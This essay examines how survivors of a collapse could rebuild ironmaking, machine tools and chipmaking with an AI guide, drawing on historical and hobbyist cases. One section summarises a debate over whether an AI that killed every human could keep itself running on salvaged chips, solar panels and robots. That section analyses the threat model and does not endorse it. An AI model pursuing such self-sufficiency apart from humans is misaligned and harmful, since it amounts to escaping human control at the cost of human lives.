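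The disagreement matters most for coal. Rodriguez's main evidence that enough remains is the North Antelope Rochelle mine, whose 2018 output she puts at double Britain's in 1850. S&P Global reports that the mine produced over 85.3 million short tons in 2019, 13.2% less than the year before, which implies about 98 million in 2018, or 89 million tonnes. The earliest figure in *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a series in the American economic database FRED, is 64.7 million long tons for 1854, or 66 million tonnes. So the mine's 2018 output exceeded Britain's in 1854 by about a third. British coal probably gave around 40% more heat per tonne, which would make the two outputs about equal in energy.

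The mine's output has since fallen, to 62 million short tons in 2023, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Coal Report 2023*. Peabody, the mine's owner, lists reserves of 1.23 billion tons on its *North Antelope Rochelle Mine* page. To meet the whole second milestone with this coal, a region of 100,000 people would burn about 176,000 tonnes a year if its engines and generators turned 10% of the heat into electricity. At that rate, the reserves would last more than 6,000 years.

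Although North Antelope Rochelle is a surface mine, its coal would be hard to dig without machines because the seam lies 15 to 107 metres down. The seam is 9 to 24 metres thick. About 1,125 people work at the mine, and they produce an average of nearly 58,000 tons each a year, whereas a British miner of the 1850s dug roughly 300. They use three draglines, which are giant cranes that scrape away the ground, and five fleets of trucks and shovels, according to Engineering News' *North Antelope Rochelle mine, US*.

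At the shallowest point, people would have to remove 15 cubic metres of earth and rock to expose 12 to 32 tonnes of coal. A worker who could dig and carry away two cubic metres a day would uncover about 1.5 to 4 tonnes of coal daily, which is better than most underground mining by hand. At the deepest point, the same work would uncover about half a tonne at most. Survivors could use the edges of such a seam but not most of it.

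They also could not use this coal in an ordinary blast furnace, because it is a low-grade power-station coal that does not form the strong lumps of coke the furnace needs. Even with the right coal, smelting iron with coke would be difficult to learn. Abraham Darby did it in 1709, but according to the Historical Metallurgy Society, furnaces designed for coke were rare in Britain until about 1780. Williams, in *The performance of Abraham Darby I's coke furnace revisited, part 2*, explains that early coke furnaces made less iron than charcoal ones and used more fuel, for physical and chemical reasons. He thinks Darby could have made twice as much iron if casting goods at the furnace had not slowed him down. A guide would know these reasons, but Kamaishi's operators also knew that coke worked elsewhere and still blocked their furnace with it.

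Charcoal avoids the problem, and it works on a large scale in Brazil. Brazil's charcoal furnaces make at least 5 million tonnes of pig iron a year, or more than 20 kilograms per Brazilian, which is twice the first milestone's rate. But much of the wood comes from eucalyptus plantations that grow several times as fast as Hopewell's woods, and the companies have chainsaws, lorries and fertiliser. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes another charcoal ironworks, also highly mechanised, that opened in 1948 with a capacity of 10,000 tons a year, began to cover its costs in 1953 and expanded to 50,000 tons in 1958.

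Wood could not support industry on the scale of Victorian Britain. In 1850 the country made 2.5 million tonnes of iron (about 120 kilograms per person), twice Wrigley's limit for charcoal. Wood is also a poor source of electricity. A region of 100,000 people that met the second milestone with wood-fired steam engines would need about 54,000 hectares of woodland, compared with perhaps 1,600 to 9,000 hectares for its iron.

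Hydropower could replace much of that fuel in the right place. The region needs an average of 11.4 megawatts. If turbines and generators captured 70% of the water's energy, a river dropping 100 metres would need a flow of 17 cubic metres a second, which many mountain regions could provide. A river dropping only 10 metres would need about 166 cubic metres a second, more than twice the average flow of the Thames near London.

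Dartnell's answer to whether people could industrialise without fossil fuels was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult" (Long Now, *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*). He suggested burning wood for heat and using renewable sources for electricity, which would work only for a small population. Economic historians disagree about how much coal mattered in the original Industrial Revolution. Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, contrast Wrigley and Kenneth Pomeranz, who consider coal central, with statistical studies that give it a minor role.

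Depletion seems to affect where people should settle more than whether they can reach the modest milestones here. People in a region with woods, a steep river and some ore could reach the first two without coal. Those in a flat, dry region far from coal might never reach the second, however good the AI's guidance.

### Which delays advice can shorten

Advice saves the most time where people would otherwise learn by failing. A guide could spot a badly angled air pipe before the smelt began, and refuse to approve a furnace until someone had measured the stream in a dry summer. Advice could also save wood. Hopewell's earth-covered stacks turned about a fifth of the wood's weight into charcoal, while the kilns FAO describes yielded 37%. A town that got close to that yield would need little more than half as much woodland, but it would have to build good kilns first.

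Planning and honest measurement would also help. Straka and Ramer report that some American furnaces stood idle in the late 1850s while their owners waited for new trees to grow. A guide would have divided the woods at the start into plots for each year's cutting. Some woodcutters stacked wood over boulders and stumps, which could cut the real volume by as much as 30%, and a camera would catch some of this cheating.

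Trees would grow no faster with an AI's help. English charcoal burners used wood that had grown for 8 to 14 years, and Hopewell's woods took about 30 years to grow. Growing time would delay a group only if it started without woods or cut them faster than they regrew. Dartnell expects forest to cover abandoned farms within a decade or two, so survivors of a disaster that killed most people might have more wood than they could use.

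Some waiting is unavoidable even with a plentiful supply. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry* describes large charcoal kilns that took about 40 days per load, including 16 days of cooling. The guide could have people build enough kilns that one was always ready to empty, but this would require more bricklaying.

Carting takes about a third of the town's labour, more than any other task. The guide could reduce it by putting the furnace close to the woods and the ore, if the stream allowed. But the town would still have to move more than 600 tonnes a year, using carts, boats and animals until it had engines.

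## Attempts to build machine tools and factories from scratch

A town that can cast iron cannot make a good steam engine until it can also bore an accurate cylinder. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but he could not get a large cylinder bored accurately enough until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new boring mill in about 1775. In older mills the cutter sat on the end of a bar that reached into the cylinder from one side, so the bar sagged and the cutter followed the bumps in the casting. Wilkinson ran the bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that one of Wilkinson's cylinders, 1.27 metres across, was nowhere off by more than the thickness of an old shilling, roughly a millimetre.

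A guide could explain Wilkinson's idea in a minute, but his mill needed a straight, stiff bar and good bearings, which people normally make on other machine tools. Survivors with no salvaged tools would have to find another way to make these parts accurately.

### Making accurate tools without accurate tools

The usual starting point is a flat surface. A worker casts three iron plates, smears a thin layer of oily pigment on one and rubs another against it. The pigment marks the high spots, and she scrapes them down with a hard steel blade, a few thousandths of a millimetre at a time. She needs the third plate because two plates can fit together perfectly without being flat, if one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow.

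Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights by which the middles of plates A, B and C bulge, with a negative number for a hollow. If A fits both B and C, then *b* = −*a* and *c* = −*a*. If B also fits C, then *c* = −*b* = *a*. So *a* = −*a*, which means *a* is zero and all three plates are flat. The worker also has to give the plates a quarter turn now and then, because three plates with the same twist can fit one another in a single position without being flat.

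A builder can use a flat plate to make a straight edge, and then use the straight edge to make a straight bed for a lathe. The lathe also needs a lead screw, which moves the cutting tool along the bed. Any error in the lead screw's thread reappears in every screw the lathe cuts.

She can file the first thread by hand, following a strip of paper wound round a rod. To improve on it, she makes a long nut that grips many turns of the thread at once, so that the nut's position depends on the average of their errors. If the errors are random and typically of size *e*, a nut that grips *n* turns is off by only about

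*e*/√*n*.

If a nut grips 100 turns of a screw, random errors of 0.1 millimetres in the thread average out to about 0.01. A cutting tool attached to the nut can then cut a second, more accurate screw. The London toolmaker Henry Maudslay made a screw whose nut had 600 threads, according to his Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles. That many threads would have reduced random errors about 25-fold.

Averaging does not help if the whole thread is slightly stretched. Workers correct this by checking the screw against a known length and adding a shaped strip that nudges the tool forwards or backwards as it travels.

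A lathe can also make parts rounder than its own spindle. If the work turns on two fixed points, wobble in the lathe's bearings hardly affects its roundness. The part can then become the spindle of the next lathe, and the worker can scrape that lathe's bed straighter than the first one's.

### From Wilkinson to Whitworth

British toolmakers took about 80 years to get from Wilkinson's millimetre to measurements finer than anyone needed for an engine.

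| Date | Advance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 1775 | Wilkinson's boring mill | About 1 mm across a 1.27-metre cylinder |
| About 1800 | Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe, followed within a few years by his bench micrometer | The micrometer read to about 0.0025 mm |
| 1840 | Joseph Whitworth describes how to scrape three plates flat | Far flatter than grinding plates together |
| 1850s | Whitworth's measuring machine | Could reportedly detect a difference of 0.000025 mm |

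The first figure in the table is the error in a finished part and the last is the smallest difference an instrument could detect, so ordinary workshop accuracy improved much less than a reader might conclude from the table.

Most of the 65 years between Wilkinson's mill and Whitworth's description of his plates probably went into discovery. A group that already had cast iron, steel, files and a guide might need two months to scrape its first plates, six months to a year to make a good screw, another year to build a lathe, and one to two years for each of the two further lathes in the third milestone. That comes to about four to six years. On these guesses, discovery took a little over 90% of the time.

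However, the estimate allows little time for training. Maudslay started work at the Woolwich arsenal at 12 and was a skilled metalworker by 18. Whitworth, James Nasmyth and Richard Roberts, three of the other leading toolmakers of the period, all later worked in his shop. Since so many of them came through one workshop, much of what they learned there was probably tacit knowledge. If a novice needs five years to become good at scraping and fitting, ten years would be a safer estimate for the three lathes.

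### A workshop from scrap

David Gingery, an American hobbyist, came closest to showing how one person could build a machine shop. In seven short books, the first published in 1980, he explains how to line a metal bucket with clay and sand, melt scrap aluminium in it over charcoal, and cast the parts of a small lathe. The builder scrapes the sliding surfaces by hand, uses the half-finished lathe to machine some of its remaining parts, and then uses the lathe to help make a metal shaper, a milling machine and a drill press. Hobbyists have made many of these machines, typically for a few hundred dollars and over months of evenings and weekends.

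Gingery's readers still buy steel bar, threaded rod, bolts, drill bits and an electric motor. The bar is already nearly straight and the rod has a fairly regular thread, so the builder is improving on accuracy that a factory created. The aluminium is also a kind of salvage. Making a kilogram of it from ore takes around 15 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a group with no usable ruins would have to cast the parts in iron, which melts about 500 degrees hotter.

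Gingery's books are good evidence of how quickly a group that can salvage from ruins could build machine tools. They suggest that an amateur with written instructions, scrap and a few good factory-made parts can build a usable lathe within about a year. This estimate may be optimistic, because his readers grew up with screws and measuring tools, and those who give up halfway rarely write about it.

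### A toaster from raw materials

Thomas Thwaites, a British design student, tried to make a cheap electric toaster from raw materials. In his talk *How I built a toaster*, he says that the one he took apart cost £3.94 and had about 400 parts, made of more than 100 materials. Metropolis' *The Cost of Convenience* counts 404 parts, including 42 fine copper wires in the power cord. Thwaites had nine months, so he settled for five materials: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel.

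A professor of mineral extraction at the Royal School of Mines explained to Thwaites how to make steel. Thwaites then built a furnace from a chimney pot, hair-dryers and a leaf blower and followed a fifteenth-century method, but the iron was not pure enough. He admits in Make's *Smelting iron ore in a microwave* (2009) that he would probably have succeeded with a few more tries. Instead he copied a 2001 industrial patent and smelted ore in a microwave oven. He told Machine Design (*A toast to reverse engineering*) that he had to experiment with times, crucibles and charcoal mixtures before he got workable iron.

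The other materials were no easier to get. Thwaites extracted copper from puddles in Wales by electrolysis and got lost in the Scottish hills looking for mica. Next Nature's *how to grow your own toaster* (2009) reports that he first thought of using crude oil for the plastic but ended up melting household waste. He melted down coins for nickel.

Thwaites's toaster cost £1,187.54 to make, about 300 times the price of the original, according to Dezeen. The Independent's *How to make a toaster* reports that he travelled 2,000 miles and destroyed three microwaves. According to the journalist Rachel Swaby, the toaster began to melt about five seconds after he plugged it in because he had not been able to insulate its wires. Thwaites considered it a partial success.

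The toaster's maker worked alone on a single object, so most of the cost and delay came from learning five trades and using each of them once. A town would divide the trades among its people, who would keep practising them. A guide could also have watched each smelt, whereas the professor only talked him through the process beforehand. But the microwave, the waste plastic and the coins all came from industry, so the toaster was far from being made entirely from raw materials.

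### Fifty machines for a village

Marcin Jakubowski, a physicist who became a farmer in Missouri, founded Open Source Ecology to design 50 machines that a village could build for itself, from tractors and ovens to circuit makers, and to publish the plans for free. NPR Illinois (2012) gave the starting cost of this "civilization starter kit" as $10,000.

Open Source Ecology had built prototypes of 18 of the 50 machines by April 2018, after ten years of work, according to its page *OSE Current Status*. At that rate the whole set would take about 28 years in total. The page mentions 3D printers, small tractors and a press that makes bricks from earth, but nothing that makes metal from ore. In the forum discussion *Machines* (2023), someone who had followed the project for years wrote that it "does not progress very much" and that its community had not grown.

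A 2025 profile that the trade association FPSA republished describes the 50 machines as still under development. Open Source Ecology was also promoting a training academy for builders that year. *Global Village Construction Set (GVCS)* (Goulding and Sulibhavi, 2026) reports renewed interest in the project's designs.

The organisation's slow pace is weak evidence of how fast survivors could work, because it is small and its members and customers can buy a tractor instead. Its work is better evidence of what such a group chooses to make. Its builders buy steel, engines, hydraulic parts and electronics because making these would take far more work than assembling them, but survivors would have to start making them before long.

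### What closure means for a factory

Engineers have studied closure most carefully for the Moon, where importing parts is extremely expensive. In 1980, a NASA study group designed a robotic factory that would make copies of itself from lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that robots would unpack and set up over a year, on a disk of melted rock 120 metres across. The factory would then make 100 tons of its own components each working year. A working year lasts two calendar years, presumably because the Sun is below the horizon half the time.

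| Working years | Calendar years | Factories, if each copies itself alone | Factories, if all work together on each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 | 20 | 512 | 12,367 |

The number of factories doubles each working year in the third column and grows about 2.7-fold in the fourth, where each new factory helps build more as soon as it is ready. But the team assumed the one-year copying time instead of deriving it from a detailed design, so the table shows how quickly copying compounds and is not evidence that a factory could copy itself in a year.

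Freitas and Gilbreath write that the factory needs closure of matter (it can make all its parts), energy (it can power all its work) and information (it can control all its work). Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that a factory could supply 90 to 96% of its own materials and parts. The engineers called the remaining 4 to 10% "vitamin parts", because the factory would need them only in small amounts but could not do without them. They included ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics.

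Making a missing part usually requires a new machine, which has parts of its own that the factory may not be able to make. Suppose that each kind of part requires, on average, *r* new kinds of part to produce it. A factory that starts with *N* kinds will eventually need

*N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *N*/(1 − *r*).

The list doubles if *r* is 0.5, becomes ten times as long if *r* is 0.9, and never ends if *r* is 1 or more. We know it does end, because the world's existing industry makes all its own machines. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same lunar factory, say that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy can be.

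The last few percent of a factory's raw materials are also harder to supply. Suppose a machine is half iron and 0.1% copper by weight, and the factory recovers 93% of each metal from lunar soil. By Freitas and Gilbreath's figures, it would have to process about 4 kilograms of soil for the iron in each kilogram of machine, but about 75 for the copper. Freitas and Gilbreath found that 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine would supply over 90% of what various designs needed. Supplying everything took 45 kilograms for a design that used 18 elements and almost 3,000 for one that used 84, as American industry did.

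Rare metals would be less of a problem on Earth, because natural processes have concentrated them in ores. Ore that is 1% copper is about 700 times richer in copper than lunar soil. Making the parts would be just as hard, though, and a region without copper would have to trade for it.

### Starting small and importing the hard parts

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes a much smaller start. The first shipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and contains diggers, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth control remotely. It is too small to copy itself, so it builds cruder equipment, roughly comparable to the machines of the 1700s, out of poor alloys. This equipment has to be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work.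 Each later generation then builds a better one.

The plan has six generations over about 20 years. Earth first sends complete machines, then finished boxes of electronics. The third generation makes 90% of its electronics on the Moon, building its own circuit boards but still importing the chips. That share rises to 95%, 99% and finally 100% in the sixth generation. Earth sends 12 to 41 tonnes in all. The resulting industry weighs between 156 and 40,000 tonnes, depending mainly on how fast the machines work.

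Metzger and colleagues call their model very rough, and they do not estimate what the technology would cost to develop. They assume that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At the commercial speeds, one generation could take up to ten years to build the next, and the whole plan could take up to about half a century. They suggest casting most parts in moulds instead, as Gingery did.

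They expect the Moon to industrialise faster than Earth did because people already know the technology and Earth will send whatever the Moon cannot yet make. A guide would give survivors only the knowledge. Salvage from the ruins could replace the shipments for a while, but the supply could not keep growing. If a region had salvaged enough bearings for 500 lathes and doubled its number of lathes every year, starting from one, it would run out of bearings after nine years. Ten times as many bearings would last only about three years longer.

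No one has built such a lunar factory, so both designs are evidence about which parts are hard to make, but not about how long a real factory would take to grow. People have used RepRap, a 3D printer, to make parts for copies of itself, but the first version, in 2008, could print only about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Its users still had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods.

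### The last few per cent

Modern machines depend on bearings, cutting alloys, insulation and electronics, each of which comes from a specialised industry. Most of them have older substitutes.

| Part | Why it is hard to make | Older substitute | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings | The hardened steel balls must match to about a thousandth of a millimetre | A shaft turning in oiled bronze | More friction and constant oiling |
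| Cutting alloys | They need tungsten or similar metals, which few regions have | Plain carbon steel | It softens when hot, so cutting is several times slower |
| Wire insulation | Plastics need a chemical industry | Varnished cotton, mica, porcelain | Bulkier, and cotton chars if the wire overheats |
| Electronic controls | They need chips | Gears, levers and a skilled operator | Slower work and years of training |

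Workshops in the 1850s built good lathes and steam engines with substitutes like these. Survivors could therefore reach the third milestone without most of the vitamin parts, provided they did not try to copy a modern lathe. In the lunar studies, too, the factory that used only 18 elements was far easier to supply than the one that used 84. The substitutes would not help with the fourth milestone, integrated circuits, which have no simpler version.

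### What a guide could add

An AI guide could save time by putting the work in the right order. A person who had read about lathes might cast one first, then find that she could not make its bed straight or its screw thread even. The guide would have her scrape plates flat while others were still building the furnace.

The AI could also design machines that people can build with crude tools, without the straight bar and identical bolts that modern engineers expect from suppliers. It could choose shapes that people can scrape by hand, put adjusting screws wherever parts are likely to fit badly, and require accuracy only where it matters. It could prepare such designs for many regions at once and change them as soon as one workshop found a fault.

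Diagnosis might be the AI's most valuable contribution. Suppose a novice turns a 200-millimetre bar and finds one end 0.1 millimetres thicker than the other. If the bar is too stiff to bend under the tool, the lathe's spindle is probably out of line with its bed by 0.05 millimetres over that length, but she could easily blame the tool or the metal. An ordinary camera could hardly detect so small a difference in thickness, but a pointer with one arm 100 times as long as the other would turn it into a movement of 10 millimetres. The AI could read the pointer and tell her which end of the headstock to shift and by how much, though she would still have to learn how hard to press the scraper.

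As far as the published record shows, nobody has built a machine shop entirely from ore and other raw materials, even with experienced people. Gingery's readers start with scrap and factory-made steel, Thwaites's toaster melted, Open Source Ecology buys its metal, and the lunar factories were never built. Many of the individual steps are well documented because British toolmakers did them with hand tools and wrote down how, but those toolmakers could buy iron, steel and food. Freitas and Gilbreath briefly mention that people could live in a lunar factory and help it reproduce, which is close to what survivors would have to do, but they did not work out how many people that would take.

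## Computing, and how long the AI's own hardware would last

Chipmaking would be the last of the four milestones because it depends on the other three. Chip makers need steady electricity for furnaces that run near 1,000°C, accurate machine tools to make pumps and lens mounts, and chemicals far purer than anything in an ironworks. Meanwhile, the AI's own chips would be ageing, and if they failed before people could replace them, the survivors would lose their adviser partway through rebuilding.

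### From relays to microprocessors

A computer consists mostly of switches that turn one another on and off. The oldest electrical kind is the relay, in which an electromagnet pulls two contacts together. A town that can draw copper wire and make springs can make relays, and the German engineer Konrad Zuse built a working computer from more than 2,000 of them in 1941. A valve switches thousands of times faster than a relay because only electrons move inside it, but it runs hot and burns out. ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, had about 18,000 valves and used about 150 kilowatts, the output of 300 salvaged car alternators running at half a kilowatt each.

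A transistor does a valve's job inside a solid crystal, using far less power.

| Device | First made | What people must add |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | 1830s | Copper wire, soft iron, springs |
| Valve | 1904–06 | A near-perfect vacuum, wires sealed through glass |
| Transistor | 1947 in germanium, 1954 in silicon | Crystals with almost no stray atoms |
| Simple integrated circuit | 1958–59 | Polished wafers, light-sensitive coatings, good lenses, strong acids, filtered air |
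| Microprocessor | 1971 | Thousands of transistors on one chip without a fatal defect |
| Processor for advanced AI | About 2020 | Tens of billions of transistors, with details tens of nanometres across |

Silicon is easy to find but hard to purify enough for chips. Heating quartz with charcoal in an electric furnace yields silicon that is 98 or 99% pure, but chip makers can tolerate only about one impurity atom in a billion. They turn the silicon into a liquid that boils at 32°C, distil it repeatedly and use hydrogen to turn the vapour back into solid silicon. Then they melt the silicon at 1,414°C, slowly pull out a single large crystal and saw it into wafers. Germanium melts at 938°C and is easier to purify, which is partly why the first transistors used it, but it is scarce.

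To put a circuit on a wafer, workers coat the wafer with photoresist, a substance that light makes easier or harder to dissolve. They project a pattern onto it, wash away the soluble parts and use acid to etch the material this uncovers. They then heat the wafer in a furnace with boron or phosphorus, which diffuses into the exposed silicon and changes how it conducts electricity. The workers repeat this for each layer, and a speck of dust at any stage can ruin a transistor.

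Engineers took 24 years to get from the first transistor to Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004. A guide would spare survivors most of the research done in those years. But the engineers could buy pure chemicals, lenses and vacuum pumps from existing industries, and survivors would have to build those industries themselves.

A region could build a computer from separate transistors before it could make integrated circuits. *The MOnSter 6502* is a copy of a 1970s microprocessor, built mostly from separate transistors on a board measuring 30 by 38 centimetres. Its working circuitry needs 3,218 transistors and 1,019 resistors. Survivors could build something similar, but they would have to make, test and connect thousands of parts.

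### Chips from a garage

Sam Zeloof, an American student, showed that one person could make a simple integrated circuit. He began collecting equipment in October 2016, while still at school, according to Hackaday's *The Fab Lab Next Door* (2017), and made a few single transistors within months. By May 2018 he had made the Z1, an amplifier chip with six transistors, in his family's garage. Hackaday's *More Details On That First Home Made Lithographically Produced IC* (2018) describes 66 steps that took about 12 hours in all.

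His second chip, the Z2, dates from August 2021, according to Hackaday's *The Zeloof Z2 Intergrated Circuit Has 100 Transistors* (2021). It was a test grid of 100 transistors and could not compute anything. Its details were about 10 micrometres across, like those on the 4004. He made 12 chips on one piece of silicon, with 1,200 transistors in total. A magazine article quoted by Cadence, which sells chip-design software, mistakenly gives that total for a single chip.

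Zeloof, in *Second IC*, reports that he made 15 of these chips and knew of at least one in which every transistor worked. This matters because larger chips are much harder to get right. If each transistor works with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chip with *n* transistors works with probability

*p*^*n*.

One perfect chip in 15 implies that about one transistor in 37 failed. At that rate, a chip with 2,300 transistors would almost never work. For one such chip in ten to work, no more than one transistor in 1,000 could fail. The improvement needed may be smaller, because Zeloof had not tested every chip and defects tend to cluster, but he would still have needed a much cleaner and more consistent process.

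He bought or scavenged nearly everything that went into the chips.

| What he used | Where he got it | What survivors would need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | eBay, 25 for $45 | Purified silicon, crystal growing, sawing and polishing |
| Photoresist | Contacts in laboratories | Organic chemistry |
| Hydrofluoric acid | Rust remover | The mineral fluorspar and sulphuric acid |
| Boron and phosphorus | Cockroach killer, phosphoric acid from Amazon | Borax, and bones or phosphate rock |
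| Vacuum pump, furnace, microscopes | Mostly eBay | Precision machining, optics and electrical controls |

A factory had already covered the Z2's wafers with a thin, clean insulating layer and a second layer of silicon, so Zeloof could avoid silane, a toxic and explosive gas, and the harshest cleaning chemicals. He had more trouble with photoresist, which suppliers would not send to a private address. He spent about two weeks trying to make a type that Kodak had developed in the 1950s, but did not finish.

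Hackaday's *Of Roach Killer and Rust Remover* (2018) mentions that discarded university equipment was also available near his home. But he had to learn the physics and build some tools himself, including a balance made from the moving part of an electrical meter.

Zeloof's work is good evidence that people can learn chipmaking skills fairly quickly. He was a determined beginner with published instructions, and he made a working chip without a clean room about a year and a half after buying his first equipment. An AI guide that could look at each wafer and suggest what had gone wrong might shorten this further. His work is little help in estimating how long survivors would need to make the supplies.

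Another hobbyist, who calls himself Dr. Semiconductor, turned a garden shed into a clean room with about 40 dust particles per cubic foot of air, according to Thubron in *DIY chip lab turns backyard shed into Class 100 cleanroom*. He used it to make a memory chip that holds 20 bits, as Posch reports in *Making RAM At Home In Your Own Semiconductor Fab* (2026). If the guide's model took up a terabyte, storing it would take 400 billion such chips. A more impressive microprocessor, which List describes in *You Can Make A Microprocessor That’s All Your Own* (2026), was designed at home but made by a paid manufacturing service.

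The quantities for the fourth milestone are tiny. If one chip in ten worked, a region would have to make 10,000 a year to get 1,000 good ones. Chips the size of the 4004 cover about 12 square millimetres, so roughly 130 fit on a 50-millimetre wafer like those Zeloof used for the Z1. The region would need about 80 wafers a year, which together weigh about 120 grams. Even if most of the silicon ended up as sawdust and scrap, a kilogram or two a year would be enough. The hard part is building the whole chain of chemical works and instruments needed to make the chips.

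Zeloof now works on part of this problem at a company he co-founded in 2022, since renamed Fab2, which designs and builds its own chip-making tools, down to the pumps and valves. It had about 84 employees in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*. This suggests a small organisation can make much of the equipment, but Fab2 still gets its metals, electronics and chemicals from an industrial economy.

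Nobody has made a chip entirely from raw materials without such an economy. A plausible guess is that it would take 10 to 20 years once a region has good lathes, steady power and sulphuric acid. The earlier estimates for a blast furnace and three lathes add up to about 6 to 16 years, so the first chips might come 16 to 36 years after the start. This assumes enough food and people for every job. Making 1,000 chips a year would take longer.

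### A useful chip and an AI's chip

The 4004 had 2,300 transistors, according to TechSpot's *This college student made his own processor in a home garage*. A chip like it could run a calculator or control a machine tool, but it could not run the guide, because it would be too slow and could not hold the AI model in its memory. The 4004 carried out about 90,000 instructions a second. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor that went on sale in 2022, has 80 billion transistors and can do roughly 10^15 simple calculations a second. At one calculation per instruction, a 4004 would need about 350 years to do what an H100 does in one second.

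Better chips would narrow the gap only slowly. A desktop processor from about 2000 could do roughly 6 billion calculations a second on about 55 watts. Matching one H100 would take around 170,000 of these processors and more than 9 megawatts, most of the power that the second milestone provides for 100,000 people. Survivors who reached the fourth milestone would therefore still have no replacement for the guide's processors. The world's chip industry, with billions of customers paying for it, took 51 years to get from the 4004 to the H100.

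### Could an AI live on salvaged chips?

People have debated how long an AI's hardware would last in the more extreme case where every human is dead. In one online exchange, a commenter called Nikola imagined being uploaded into any computer and controlling any 10,000 robots in the world. Nikola doubted that it would be easy to survive for more than a few years and eventually build new processors.

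The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that there would be no hurry to build processors, because the AI would inherit every one on the planet. As he understood it, chips have a working half-life of several decades, especially when unused, so he expected billions to be usable a century later, perhaps after minor repairs. He thought that new chips still packed in warehouses or on their way to customers would alone number in the millions.

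AI Impacts, a research group, is more pessimistic and concludes that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too. It estimates that a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most advanced AI, lasts about 5 to 7 years. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies at each step and much of the knowledge in engineers' heads. Lee doubts that abandoned chip plants could be restarted because they depend on the same kind of knowledge. A commenter objected that AI Impacts' argument ignored "obvious partial mitigations".

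In other discussions, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, imagined a highly capable AI on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Every chip and panel that the robots salvaged could run another copy of the AI. The AI would keep its chips cool and free of dust, and it could take as long as it needed to build a chip industry. It could also use simpler methods than today's manufacturers, who care about cost more than simplicity.

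One opponent argued that the electricity grid would collapse within days. Once he realised that the panels would not depend on the grid, he agreed that the AI could rebuild "painfully and slowly". Another commenter suspected that robots built from scrap would be clumsier than the ones that built them, so each generation would get worse. An AI that guides people would avoid this problem because people would do the manual work, and they can search ruins and repair wiring without using up any chips.

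Byrnes admits that his case depends on how much computing power an AI needs. An AI that needs one processor could run on computers that survivors find in a few offices, but one that needs 10,000 could run only in something like a surviving data centre. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI could use human machines and computers until it had built its own. But this argument assumes that the AI starts with a working industrial base, which survivors would lack.

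### What fails first

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, by Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, finds that GPU reliability depended on how well the machine got rid of heat. The study draws on more than 100,000 years of combined GPU use in Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years with 18,688 GPUs. Titan's operators had to have the GPUs reworked three times, twice because of the mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards. Evidence from large computers like Titan fits neither a fixed lifetime of 5 to 7 years nor a simple half-life of decades.

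Owners replace working processors after five or six years because newer ones do more for the same electricity, so Titan's retirement doesn't mean that its GPUs had worn out. Survivors would have no newer processors to buy. The study can't show that GPUs last for decades, and neither can *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors in 1,168 more recent GPUs, including H100s.

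The physics of ageing supports Branwen's distinction between chips in use and chips in storage. Transistors slow down as electric fields create defects in them. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this happens faster at higher voltages and temperatures, and in transistors that are stressed for more of the time. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) notes that part of the damage heals when the voltage is off, and that ageing has become a bigger problem as transistors have shrunk. Home computers from around 1980 that still work are therefore only weak evidence of how long an H100 would last.

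Engineers often estimate the benefit of cooling with the Arrhenius equation. Lowering a chip's temperature from *T*₂ to *T*₁ slows ageing by a factor of

e^((*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)),

where the temperatures are in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E* is the energy needed to set off the damage. With a typical *E* of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 40°C ages about 19 times more slowly than one at 80°C. The guide could achieve this by running more slowly. The equation covers only some kinds of failure, though. Solder joints crack as they repeatedly warm and cool, and damp corrodes connectors even in storage.

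The parts around the chips are likely to fail sooner.

| Part | Typical life | What survivors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling fans | About 6 years of constant use | Fit new bearings, or use large metal fins or water |
| Power supplies | 10 to 15 years, less if hot | Replace their capacitors |
| Batteries | 5 to 15 years | Recast lead plates, or run only by day or on water power |
| Solar panels | 25 to 30 years by design, often longer | Keep them clean and replace corroded wiring |
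| Solar inverters | 10 to 15 years | Connect the panels to batteries directly |
| Hard drives | Often 5 to 10 years | Keep several copies |
| Flash memory | Years without power, less if worn | Rewrite the data regularly |

Power supplies often fail because the liquid in their capacitors dries out. As a rule of thumb, a capacitor's life doubles with every 10°C of cooling. One that lasts 2,000 hours at 105°C would last 128,000 hours at 45°C, or about 15 years. Survivors might make cruder, bulkier replacements from foil and paper, as the prisoners at Sandakan did for their radio.

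Byrnes is probably right about solar panels. Most lose between 0.5% and 1% of their output a year, so a panel that stayed dry inside would still produce 60 to 78% of its original output after 50 years. If the guide ran on a server with eight H100s, which draws up to 10 kilowatts, running it day and night would take about 150 large panels, plus batteries. A small water turbine might be better, because people in the region could repair it themselves.

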